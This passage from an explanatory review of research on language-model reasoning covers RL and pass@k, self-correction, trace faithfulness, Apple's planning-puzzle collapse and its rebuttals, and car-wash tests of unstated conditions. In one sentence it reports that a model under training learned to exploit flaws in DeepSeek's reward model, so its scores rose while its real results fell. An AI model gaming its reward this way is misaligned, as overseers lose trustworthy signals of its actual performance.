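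A hypothetical example shows how both can happen. A base model has a 2% chance of solving each of two problems, and training raises the first to 60% but lowers the second to 0.01%. The average success rate on one attempt rises from 2% to 30%. But the chance of solving the second problem at least once in 256 attempts is now only 2.5%, so average pass@256 falls from 99% to about 51%. Training has made the model favor an approach that usually works and almost never try another that occasionally did.

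A high pass@k can overstate what the base model can do, because a correct final answer may be a guess. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses have about a 23% chance of including the correct one.

The distinction between improving existing abilities and creating new ones is also a problem, because making a model more reliable at steps it can already do can produce what any user would call a new ability. Suppose a task takes ten steps and the base model gets each step right 20% of the time. It would complete the whole task about once in ten million attempts, so 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If training raises the success rate for each step to 90%, the model completes the task about 35% of the time.

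One reply to Yue and colleagues is based on this kind of composition. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* reports that models learn new skills in reinforcement learning by composing old ones. *ProRL* reports that prolonged training expands the range of problems a model can solve. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), which cites both papers, describes the contribution of reinforcement learning as "a few decisions the base model would not make". That would be a small change to the text, but one different decision early in a solution can alter everything after it.

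*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* argues that standard training stalls because a model fails every attempt at problems just beyond its reach, and so learns nothing from them. The paper argues that training can pass this limit with a curriculum, a planned sequence of problems, and that "some external structure is needed" before rewards become informative.

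The most reasonable reading is that standard training mainly makes a model more likely to solve problems it could already solve, while longer or better-organised training can extend what it is able to do. The dispute matters for the interpolation claim, since a model that only became more reliable would stay close to what it had learned from its training text. It doesn't affect the supplied-frame claim, because every problem in a pass@k test comes with an answer key.

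### Catching an error without being told

Before 2025, researchers often taught models to correct themselves by fine-tuning them on examples of corrections. Gandhi and colleagues note that this required carefully engineered data. The question with reasoning models is how well they notice errors that nobody has pointed out.

Kou and colleagues tested whether models write "wait" more often after an error. They took the correct opening steps of a solution, made a copy with one arithmetic error, and had the model continue both. The version of OLMo-3 trained with reinforcement learning wrote "wait" within two sentences in 73.7% of the cases with an error and 25.4% of the cases without one. The base model did so in 47.1% and 19.9%. So training made the model more sensitive to errors, but also somewhat more likely to write "wait" when there was no error.

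The chance that a "wait" follows a real error depends on how common errors are. If one step in ten is wrong, then out of 1,000 steps the trained model will write "wait" after about 74 of the 100 wrong ones and about 229 of the 900 correct ones. Only about a quarter of its "waits" then follow a real error, barely more than the base model's fifth. Training helps mainly by reducing the number of errors the model fails to flag.

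After flagging a possible error, a model still has to correct it, and the evidence on that step is less encouraging. Kou and colleagues cite earlier work that found that reflections after a first answer mostly confirm it. Liu and colleagues found that R1-Zero's answers with self-reflection were not necessarily more accurate than those without. That comparison is hard to interpret, though, because a model may reflect more often on questions that are harder for it.

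The errors in Kou and colleagues' test were all arithmetical, so the rules of arithmetic were enough to detect them. There is no similar rule for detecting a mistaken framing of the problem, such as the assumption that the bakery's prices were to blame.

### Whether the trace does the work

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, thinks it is a mistake to treat the trace as the place where reasoning happens, as the argument so far has done. *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, a 2026 essay in Quanta Magazine, sets out his working hypothesis that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval". On this view, a model has absorbed an enormous number of written examples of reasoning, and it produces an answer by loosely recalling and combining pieces of them. The trace helps because it adds text to the model's input that makes a good continuation more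 likely. Kambhampati compares it to mumbling to jog one's memory, where the exact words hardly matter. He places the process between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching.

Several experiments support him. In 2025 his laboratory replaced a model's correct traces with incorrect or irrelevant ones, and its performance on a formal reasoning task did not fall. A model trained only on correct traces still sometimes wrote an invalid trace and then a correct solution. In 2024 researchers at New York University found that strings of dots could work in place of a readable trace. In 2025 researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, found that 30% to 60% of the steps in open reasoning models' traces had minimal causal effect on the answers to mathematics questions, and that cutting half of the steps barely hurt performance.

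These results show clearly that a readable trace need not be a record of how the model reached its answer. They are weaker evidence that the trace does nothing. By the same figures, 40% to 70% of the steps had more than a minimal effect. Deleting a step also underestimates its importance if the trace contains the same result twice, because the model can do without either copy but not both. The result with dots doesn't hold everywhere either, as placeholder tokens did not help Llama in Gandhi and colleagues' experiment. They also found that wrong solutions with the right habits worked as well as correct ones, which fits a middle position in which the pattern of the trace matters more than the truth of each line.

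Because the reward depends on the answer, a trace can contain steps that have no effect on the answer without lowering the reward. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measured causal importance by cutting the trace off at successive points and seeing how much the model's prediction changed. It measured verifiability by giving the trace to a second model and seeing whether it pointed clearly to one answer. It concluded that rewarding outcomes alone ensures neither property, and it also tried rewarding them directly.

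Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI rejects much of this criticism. He told Quanta Magazine that Apple's earlier negative results on puzzles came from a quirk of training that models since GPT-5.5 do not have. He also pointed to OpenAI's proof on the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics, and said the model produced it through its own chain of thought, without a proof checker. OpenAI published a rewritten summary of that chain of thought rather than the original, so outsiders cannot examine which steps mattered. Still, the proof shows that a model can get a long argument right. The critics Quanta Magazine interviewed accept that the models work and that findings about smaller, open models may not hold for the newest ones.

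Kambhampati's hypothesis could explain why the interpolation claim would be true. Its term "approximate" needs a definition in advance, as "close" does. The hypothesis does little to support the supplied-frame claim, because a model that works by retrieval might retrieve a frame as well as a solution, much as Simon's architect does.

### Who supplies the frame in training

The questions used for R1's rule-based rewards were almost fully specified. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the 26,000 mathematics questions averaged 122 tokens each, which leaves little room for irrelevant facts. DeepSeek excluded proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. The 22,000 science questions were multiple choice, so they included the possible answers. About 8,000 bug-fixing problems were less fully specified, though automatic tests still checked the results. The model received defective code and a description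 of the fault, and it had to interpret the description and find the part of the code responsible.

Attempts to loosen the requirement have not removed it. *SARL* (2026) describes the dependence on objective answers and automatic checks as a bottleneck in fields where the truth is ambiguous. *DARL* (2026) discusses rewards that need no separate verifier because they measure the model's confidence in a reference answer after it writes its reasoning trace, but somebody still has to supply that answer.

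A checkable reward requires the trainer to have a test of success, but the trainer doesn't have to put it in the prompt. In a simulated bakery, for example, the model could be told only "Sales are down, do something", be allowed to look through the records and question the owner, and earn a reward if enough customers come in June. The advantage formula would work unchanged, but the model would have to find the goal, the relevant facts and the possible actions for itself. If no attempt in the group found the bus stop, there would be nothing to reinforce, as in the first row of the table, so the base model would need to frame the problem correctly at least occasionally.

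DeepSeek also gave R1 some practice in working out what a user wants. For tasks such as writing, its fine-tuning examples included reasoning traces in which the model first considered who the user was and what they needed, including unstated needs. Where answers could not be checked automatically, DeepSeek scored them with a reward model, a second model trained on 66,000 ranked pairs of answers. Under the ranking instructions, if a prompt was ambiguous, a request for clarification ranked above an answer based on assumptions. But DeepSeek used these rewards for only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage. With longer use, the model being trained learned to exploit flaws in the scoring, and in one run its scores rose while its results in programming contests got worse.

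In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the journal version of DeepSeek's paper, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) expect machines trained this way to surpass people at tasks that a verifier can evaluate. Some of these tasks are ill-structured. For example, an automatic check can count the bakery's customers before nine in the morning, even though the owner never mentioned them.

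## Planning puzzles with every rule stated

Planning puzzles are among the least open-ended problems. The prompt gives the starting position, the goal and every legal move, and a program can check the answer, so the model has all four parts of the frame before it begins. Models that lacked only the ability to build a frame should succeed here, but in June 2025 researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models failed completely once such puzzles reached a moderate size.

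### Apple's experiment

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, chose four puzzles that they could make harder one step at a time:

| Puzzle | Task and main rule | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move *n* discs to the third of three pegs, one at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one | 2^*n* − 1 moves |
| Checker Jumping | Swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers on a line with one empty space, never moving backwards | (*n* + 1)^2 − 1 moves |
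| River Crossing | Take *n* actors and their agents across in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 moves for three pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of *n* blocks, moving only the top block of a stack | Roughly proportional to *n* |

The researchers tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, DeepSeek's R1 and its ordinary model V3, OpenAI's o3-mini at two settings, and a smaller model trained on R1's output. They analysed 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size, and allowed the Claude and DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens per answer. A simulator carried out the moves, and an answer failed if it contained any illegal move.

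On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, both kinds scored close to zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight discs.

Claude's traces changed in a similar way. On easy puzzles, it often found the right solution early and then explored wrong ones. On medium puzzles, it tried wrong solutions first and reached the right one late. On hard puzzles, it often settled on an early wrong solution and never recovered.

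The models' reasoning traces grew longer as puzzles got harder, but became shorter again near the point of collapse, although most of the token allowance was still unused. When Shojaee and colleagues put an algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same number of discs. Carrying out a known method should take much less work than discovering one, so the researchers concluded that the models have trouble even following logical steps.

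### How errors add up

To move the largest of *n* discs, a player must first move the *n* − 1 discs above it to the spare peg, and move them back on top of it afterwards. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so ten discs need 2^10 − 1 = 1,023 moves. If a model gets each move right with probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of a perfect run is *p*^1023. That is about 36% if the model is 99.9% reliable on each move, and about one in 29,000 if it is 99% reliable.

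| Discs | Moves | Perfect run at 99% per move | At 99.9% | At 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0 | 2% | 66% |

If a model's error rate per move stays constant, each extra disc roughly squares its chance of solving the puzzle, so even a small error rate can look like a sudden collapse. R1 solved 18.2% of its eight-disc puzzles, which corresponds to about 99.3% reliability per move. At that rate it would solve about 3% of nine-disc puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues reported that R1 collapsed at nine discs, which we would expect even if its reliability per move had not changed.

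A constant error rate doesn't explain everything, though. With a constant rate, the first mistake would come at about the same move however many discs there were, but Claude got through more than 100 moves with ten discs and failed before move 50 with twelve. Random token choice isn't the main cause either, because R1 collapsed at eight discs even when it always chose the most likely token. In River Crossing with three pairs, models went wrong as early as the fourth of 11 moves. Errors that early suggest the models couldn't work out what to do, rather than occasionally slipping.

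In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested how well models carry out a plan when they don't have to make one. Each turn, they gave the model a word, and it had to look up the word's number in a list and add it to a running total. Without thinking, most models did the first step almost perfectly, but even the best model tested, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. The models also made more mistakes in later turns when the researchers planted wrong totals in the conversation.

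Thinking removed that effect in the Qwen3 models and made much longer runs possible. In a single turn, with at least 80% accuracy required, Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432 steps and GPT-5 completed 2,176. Raising a model's reliability per step from 99% to 99.9% increases the number of steps it has an even chance of completing from about 69 to about 693.

Error correction can take this much further. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, using GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without extended thinking. Their harness prompted the model for one move at a time, giving it only the current position, the previous move and a strategy. It collected several answers for each move and accepted the first answer to lead every other by three votes. If one answer in a thousand is wrong and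 the errors are independent, this vote picks a wrong move about once in a billion moves, so the chance of any mistake in the whole run is about 0.1%. The harness also discarded overlong or badly formatted answers, because the model tended to repeat its errors in them.

This shows that length alone does not stop language models from solving a puzzle. But people had divided the task into single moves and written the strategy into the prompt, so the model had more than a complete formulation of the problem.

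### Output limits, impossible crossings and tools

The best-known reply to Apple is Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Lawsen credited Claude Opus with most of the writing. The paper argued that the models had run out of output tokens, or had expected to. At about ten tokens per move, listing the moves for 13 discs takes some 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 allowed. In a replication, models wrote that they would stop to avoid making the answer too long. When Lawsen instead asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 discs, several models wrote one with very high accuracy.

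The output limit cannot explain failures at eight discs, where the list of moves takes only about 2,550 tokens. In the corrected version, Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before the limit and that the trials with programs were too few to support firm statistical conclusions. Lawsen suggests that models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write. Shojaee and colleagues replied that in puzzles with ten discs the first wrong move usually came within about the first 100 moves, long before a model could have run out of space.

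Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested Lawsen's explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. It still failed consistently from about eight discs, and its individual answers also became shorter near that point. Two copies of the model working in dialogue did worse. They usually made legal moves but went back and forth without getting closer to the goal. Meyerson and colleagues succeeded with a smaller model probably because they supplied the strategy and corrected errors by voting, whereas Gemini had to work out its next moves from the middle of a puzzle.

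Lawsen's objection to River Crossing was stronger. Apple had used a boat for three people in all the larger puzzles, and models scored zero for not solving puzzles with six or more pairs, which have no solution with that boat. Shojaee and colleagues removed these cases from a revised version of their paper, but noted that most models had already failed at three pairs. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues then gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable crossings. It had little trouble with a boat for two, the size Apple used for three pairs, and it reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four. The hardest case was five pairs with a boat for three.

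The 100-pair puzzle is easier than it sounds. Two pairs cross together and one pair brings the boat back, and repeating this gets everybody across in 197 trips without separating an actor from their agent. No similar routine works with a boat that holds only three people. So the length of a solution is a poor measure of how hard it is to find.

Blocks World had a smaller fault of the same kind. According to Lawsen, its prompt asked for the shortest sequence of moves, which is much harder to compute than a sequence that merely works, but the simulator accepted any working sequence. The researchers had chosen these puzzles for their clear rules, yet they set an impossible goal in one and misstated what counted as success in another.

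Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, tested how models perform when they can run programs. Restricted to text, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini failed at River Crossing with five pairs and a boat for three, and in some cases declared solvable puzzles "logically impossible". With access to Python, it solved a puzzle with 20 pairs and a boat for four. Its first method failed in a simulation it had written, so it dropped that method and found one that worked. GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model with the same access, used a faulty method on that puzzle and did not detect the error. These are a few documented sessions, not measured success rates, but they show a reasoning model backtracking because of evidence it had gathered itself.

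Shojaee and colleagues answered that the models have probably seen programs for these puzzles in training, so running one is weak evidence of whether a model can follow the steps itself. They compared it to using software in an exam on integration by hand. This is a fair defence of what they measured, though anyone who wanted the discs moved would let the model write the program. Access to Python changes the available actions, which are part of the frame, so the two sides were testing different problems.

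If a model already knows how to solve the Tower of Hanoi and fails by making slips, putting the algorithm in the prompt should not help. To rule this out as the reason the algorithm did not help, Shojaee and colleagues also supplied one for Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, and got a similar result. However, that algorithm tries possible moves one after another and backtracks from dead ends. It does not tell the model which move is right, and working through it by hand can take far more steps than the solution itself. The failure on Checker Jumping is therefore weak evidence that models cannot follow instructions.

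### Newer models

Quanta Magazine gives no test results to support Sébastien Bubeck's statement that models since GPT-5.5 don't have the problem, and Bubeck said it would be interesting to revisit Apple's findings. Subbarao Kambhampati, however, thinks Apple found the limit on how many steps the models' training had prepared them to follow, and that newer models have raised this limit without removing it.

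In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing. Accuracy again dropped abruptly once the puzzles passed a certain size, often by more than 50%. Utsho and colleagues take an abrupt drop as a sign that a model relies on rough heuristics instead of an algorithm, but a model that applies the right algorithm with a small error rate would also show such a drop, as their own formula for the Tower of Hanoi implies. The result also doesn't settle Bubeck's claim, because GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview are both older than GPT-5.5.

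Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) report more favourable results in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They wrote 360 new tasks in eight areas taken from an international planning competition, such as stacking blocks, running lifts and delivering packages. The models had no tools, and a program checked every plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, while the best of three specialised planning programs solved 234 with a limit of 30 minutes per task. GPT-5 solved 205, including a lift task for which its plan had 1,729 steps. Models can therefore produce correct plans longer than the solution for ten discs, although the best model still failed on almost a third of the tasks.

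### Renaming the actions

Doubts about whether models can plan are older than reasoning models. *PlanBench* (2022) introduced a set of planning tests that includes a block-stacking puzzle in two versions. The second, Mystery Blocksworld, has the same structure but different words. For example, picking up a block becomes "attack", which requires "province", "planet" and "harmony" and results in "pain". Since both versions state the whole frame, a lower score on the second must come from the loss of familiar words. The comparison therefore tests the interpolation claim.

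In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) tested models on both versions of 600 problems with three to five blocks. The best ordinary model solved 62.6% of the plain problems, but no ordinary model reached 5% on the renamed ones. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, solved 97.8% of the plain problems, 52.8% of the renamed ones, and 37.3% when random strings replaced the names. In a follow-up, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), o1-preview solved 52% of delivery problems with random names. It solved only 23.6% of a set of longer block problems with ordinary names and six to 20 blocks.

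The effect of renaming has since become much smaller in the best models. Corrêa and colleagues also replaced every name in their tasks with a random string:

| Model | Tasks solved with ordinary names | With random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

Recognising the disguised planning areas doesn't seem to explain Gemini's score. Its traces show that it consistently recognised four of the eight areas from their structure alone, so a defender of the interpolation claim could argue that it drew on similar tasks from its training. But the number of tasks it solved fell by seven in each group, from 104 to 97 in the four areas it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the four it never recognised. Gemini solved almost as many of the new tasks when the names were meaningless, which counts heavily against the view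 that models can plan only when the wording is familiar. However, all eight areas are well known among planning researchers and may resemble tasks in the training data in other ways.

### What failure in a complete frame can show

Apple's Tower of Hanoi results don't support the claim that reasoning models can handle only problems already formulated for them, because the prompt had already formulated the puzzle. The results do show that the models of early 2025 sometimes failed even when given a complete formulation.

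These puzzle results are also weak evidence about whether those models could have formulated a problem themselves. Many people would make a mistake if they had to write out all 1,023 moves without touching the discs, but that wouldn't show that they couldn't run a bakery. A manager may be able to find the moved bus stop but not add up a year of till receipts without an error, or the reverse.

The puzzles matter more for interpreting failures elsewhere. When a model does badly at a long, open-ended task, it may have misunderstood the situation, or it may have understood it but made a mistake that ruined the later steps. The final result looks the same either way. If supplying what was missing from the problem's formulation doesn't improve the result, the model probably failed in execution, and better error checking may help more than a better description.

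These puzzles test whether a model can recognise that a goal cannot be reached. This ability is directly useful for building frames, because a solver who never notices that a goal is impossible has no reason to question it. Valmeekam and colleagues gave o1-preview 100 block puzzles with impossible goals, and it identified only 27 as impossible. For 54 it produced a full plan that could not work. In the version with random names, it also declared 11.5% of the solvable puzzles impossible, the same mistake that o4-mini later made with River Crossing.

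Longer thinking may do little to help models judge which states can be reached and which conditions every successful plan must pass through. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave open models of up to 27 billion parameters 1,040 questions about planning and analysed which ones each model got right. Two separate abilities explained the pattern best. The first, working out whether an action is allowed and what it changes, improved with larger models and longer reasoning traces. The second, judging reachable states and necessary conditions, hardly improved with either, and strength in the first could not make up for weakness in the second.

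Huang and colleagues tested models much smaller than Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the leading models may not share the weakness. A model that does have it may get better at making each move without getting better at noticing that it is working on the wrong problem.

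## The car wash question and other unstated conditions

In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon asked four chat assistants whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away in order to wash a car. All four recommended walking. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich repeated the question for Opper, a company that sells access to language models. Each model had to choose one of the two answers and give a reason. On a single try, 42 of the 53 chose walking, usually because the distance was short and walking saves fuel. Over ten tries each, five models were right every time and 33 were never right. Results varied widely among reasoning models. Grok-4 and Gemini 3 Pro were right ten times, GPT-5 seven times and Kimi K2 Thinking twice. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, an older model without a reasoning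 trace, was also right ten times. Wunderlich left every model on its default settings, so the test doesn't show whether more thinking would have helped.

The car wash question gives the goal and two possible actions, and success plainly means a clean car. The only part of the frame it omits is a relevant fact, that the car has to make the trip too. Models have this information. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times, with the distance set at 100 metres, and the model recommended walking every time. When Jo then asked how the car would get washed if its owner walked, the model corrected itself in 19 of the 20 cases. The hard part was using a known fact without a hint, which is the frame problem in its broader sense.

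A model can also give the correct answer without taking into account that the car needs to be at the car wash. On the single try, a model called Sonar chose driving on the grounds that walking burns calories, and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than a 50-metre drive. Other models may choose driving only because they are biased towards it. To find out whether a model has taken the car into account, a researcher has to check that its answer changes when the car no longer matters, for example when the person only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash.

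### How distance competes with the need for the car

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, began with seven open models, whose probabilities anyone can read directly. They gave each model the question, cut in before it could write anything, and compared how likely it was to answer "walk" or "drive":

score = ln(probability of "walk" / probability of "drive")

A positive score means the model prefers walking, and a negative score means it prefers driving. Li and colleagues then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, both for the car wash and for a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. At 100 metres, six of the seven models preferred walking to the car wash in all six wordings of the question.

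If a model treated the car's presence as a requirement, it would prefer driving at every distance, and its scores for the car wash would form a flat line below zero. No model showed this. In each one, the scores for the car wash fell with distance in much the same way as the scores for the coffee shop, but from a lower starting point:

| Model | Coffee shop at 10 m | Car wash at 10 m | Average difference over all distances | Shortest tested distance at which it would drive to the car wash |
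|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | −10.1 | 1 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −2.9 | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 10 m |

The need for the car affected Qwen3-4B far more than the other two models, but it still chose walking for short distances because its preference for doing so was so strong. GPT-OSS-120B, which had hardly any preference for walking to begin with, gave the right answer even though the need for the car affected it the least.

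Requiring a flat line is strict, because a model whose score varies but stays below zero still always gives the right answer. The sweeps also test models without giving them a chance to reason. GPT-OSS-120B did well in them, but when Wunderlich had it write a reason, it chose driving only once in ten tries. The sweeps are good evidence of a model's first inclination, but they provide little evidence of how extended thinking changes it.

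To see how common such errors are, Li and colleagues gave 14 models 500 prompts they had written, this time letting the models answer in full. The models averaged 84.2% accuracy on the 142 prompts in which an unstated condition ruled out the obvious choice. Their accuracy was only 61.5% when the condition was that some object had to be present, as with the car. On those prompts, Llama 4 Scout scored 29.4%, DeepSeek R1 57.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 91.1%. Average accuracy was between 81.7% and 93.3% for each of the other four kinds of condition, which included a means that can't do the job, such as carrying a sofa on foot, and a shop that doesn't offer the service.

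Accuracy was also lower when the wording made the tempting option more attractive. In 19 scenarios, each written in three versions that varied this attraction, accuracy was 70.0% when the option looked very attractive, as when the car wash is 50 metres from the front door, and 84.3% when it looked least attractive.

### Selectivity

Most of the 500 prompts could not show whether models were merely being cautious. Li and colleagues had rewritten 141 of them to remove the condition, and 11 of the 14 models did worse on these versions, but the rewrites usually changed much else too. They therefore built 100 closely matched pairs. One pair differs only in whether the object is a couch, which is too heavy to carry, or a lamp. Five human raters judged each version, and a pair qualified only if the change reversed the raters' preferred action. Ten models then answered every prompt seven times, choosing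 between two labelled options. Li and colleagues had set their main analysis in advance. The design is close to the test proposed earlier for the bakery.

Let *p*_A be the probability that a model chooses the action the condition calls for, such as driving, when the condition applies. Let *p*_R be the probability that it still chooses that action once the condition has been removed. Selectivity is the difference:

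*S* = *p*_A − *p*_R

A model that always answers "drive" has *p*_A = 1 and *p*_R = 1, so *S* = 0, although it would get full marks on an ordinary test made up only of car wash questions. A model that answers by coin toss also has *S* = 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a condition that applied, but it acted on conditions that no longer applied 18.4% of the time, so its selectivity is 1.000 − 0.184 = 0.816.

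| | *p*_A | *p*_R | *S* | *p*_A where an object must be present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 0.96 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 | not reported |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 0.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 0.28 |

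DeepSeek V4 Pro was the only model to score higher than the raters, but its lead of 0.009 is too small to matter. The raters' score is also inflated, because Li and colleagues kept only the pairs on which the raters largely agreed.

All ten models acted on absent conditions more often than they missed real ones, so ordinary accuracy overstates how well they do. GPT-5.4 was right 91.6% of the time when the condition applied and 69.4% of the time when it did not, an average of 80.5%.

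These results count against the supplied-frame claim for the best models, at least where the missing fact is simple. A model that finds the relevant fact for itself should usually change its answer when that fact changes. DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 88 of the 100 pairs, Claude Opus 4.6 in 81, and Llama 4 Scout in 41. But the prompts were short and listed both actions, and the conditions were common knowledge, whereas the bakery manager had no list of options and had to find a bus stop among a year's records.

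The weaker models' results fit the claim much better, because these models could use a fact once somebody had pointed it out. Li and colleagues also tested versions with an added clause that stated the condition, such as that the couch was far too heavy to carry. This raised Llama 4 Scout's score from 0.80 to 0.97 and GPT-OSS-120B's from 0.87 to 0.98. An irrelevant clause of the same length, about the couch's grey cover, made almost no difference.

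Li and colleagues conclude that leading models have not solved the car wash problem. That is true of GPT-5.4, which made no errors on the other four kinds of condition but missed more than half of those about presence. The conclusion is harsh on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which missed none of them. These two models still make the opposite error, seeing a requirement where there isn't one.

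The newest models in these tests date from July 2026, so the results don't cover Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. Li and colleagues also didn't vary how long the models could think. Later answers to the original question are mixed. In Opper's *I want to wash my car*, a poll of models, 36 of 49 still chose walking. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll*, Claude Opus 4.8 chose driving in a single run and explained that the car had to be there. The question has been famous since February, so newer models may have been trained on it. Testing them on a new set of pairs would be more informative than repeating the same question.

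### Whether a better prompt helps

Jo tested which prompts would make Claude Sonnet 4.5 get the question right. Telling the model that it was an expert adviser did not help. With a second prompt, which added facts about the user, including that her Honda Civic was parked in the driveway, the model was right in 6 of 20 tries. With a third, which added no new facts but told the model to set out the situation, the task, the action and the result, in that order, it was right in 17 of 20.

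The line where the model described the task seems to have made the difference. In all 17 correct answers, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash, while in the three wrong ones it described getting the person there. Once the model has written that the car must go, it can use that fact in the rest of the answer. The prompt supplied a procedure for framing the problem, and the model filled in the content.

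The fix was fragile. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, tried the same four steps on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. With a ten-line prompt, the model was right in all 100 tries. Jo then put the steps inside the prompt of a working product, an interview coach with more than 60 lines of instructions. There, the model was right in 0 of 20 tries with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

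Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which push the model to give its conclusion before the reasoning that could inform it. In one answer, the model opened with "Short answer: Walk", worked through the four steps, found that the car had to be driven there, and ended by recommending driving. Extended thinking was off in these trials. With it on, the model could have reasoned before giving the visible answer, so the result may not apply to reasoning models in normal use. Jo also didn't try Sonnet 4.6 without the four steps, so it is unclear how much they contributed to its perfect score.

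Another problem is that Jo tested only the version in which driving is right. Suppose a prompt makes a model more cautious in general, raising *p*_A from 0.80 to 0.95 and *p*_R from 0.20 to 0.35. Accuracy on car wash questions rises by 15 points, but selectivity stays at 0.60, so the model is no better at telling when the car matters.

Li and colleagues tested three instructions on four models: think step by step, list the conditions that must hold, or break the goal into the steps and resources it needs. Only one of the 12 combinations reliably improved selectivity, and the gain was small. Breaking down the goal raised R1's score by 0.041. Asking GPT-5.4 to list conditions raised *p*_A by 0.004 and *p*_R by 0.049, so its selectivity fell. The same instruction had seemed to work on the earlier set of 500 prompts, where it raised the share that GPT-5.4 got right in all ten tries from 65.8%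 to 74.8%.

Some of these models had little room to improve. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, already had a perfect *p*_A. GPT-5.4 had more room because it missed about half the conditions about presence, but none of the three prompts helped it with more than a tiny fraction of them. Jo's four steps might do better, since they helped a model that had been wrong every time, but nobody can tell without also asking about the gift card.

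### Noticing a problem and answering anyway

Some models mention the unstated condition but answer as if it didn't apply. In Wunderlich's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through the wash, but it still chose walking.

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, wrote 1,145 questions about plans that cannot work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or refuelling an electric car at a petrol station. They added prices, distances and times that could lead a model to start calculating. A model passed if it pointed out the impossibility and declined to plan around it. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest of 12 models, with 54.8%, and GPT-5.5 scored 45.5%. Models did worse when the prompts contained more numbers. Wu and colleagues selected questions that made a strong model fail, so these figures don't measure how often such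 errors happen in ordinary use.

GLM-5.1 noticed the problem and refused in 27.1% of cases, but noticed it and helped anyway in 44.0%. Wu and colleagues took cases of the second kind from four models and asked about the impossible step directly, without the surrounding task. More than 90% of the answers were then right. They conclude that the models have the knowledge and that the task suppresses it. The result is less surprising given that the models had already noticed the problem in those cases. Telling a model to check whether a plan was feasible also raised its score considerably. But every plan in the set was impossible, so a model that objected to everything would have scored 100%. The prompts that raised scores should therefore be tested with paired scoring too.

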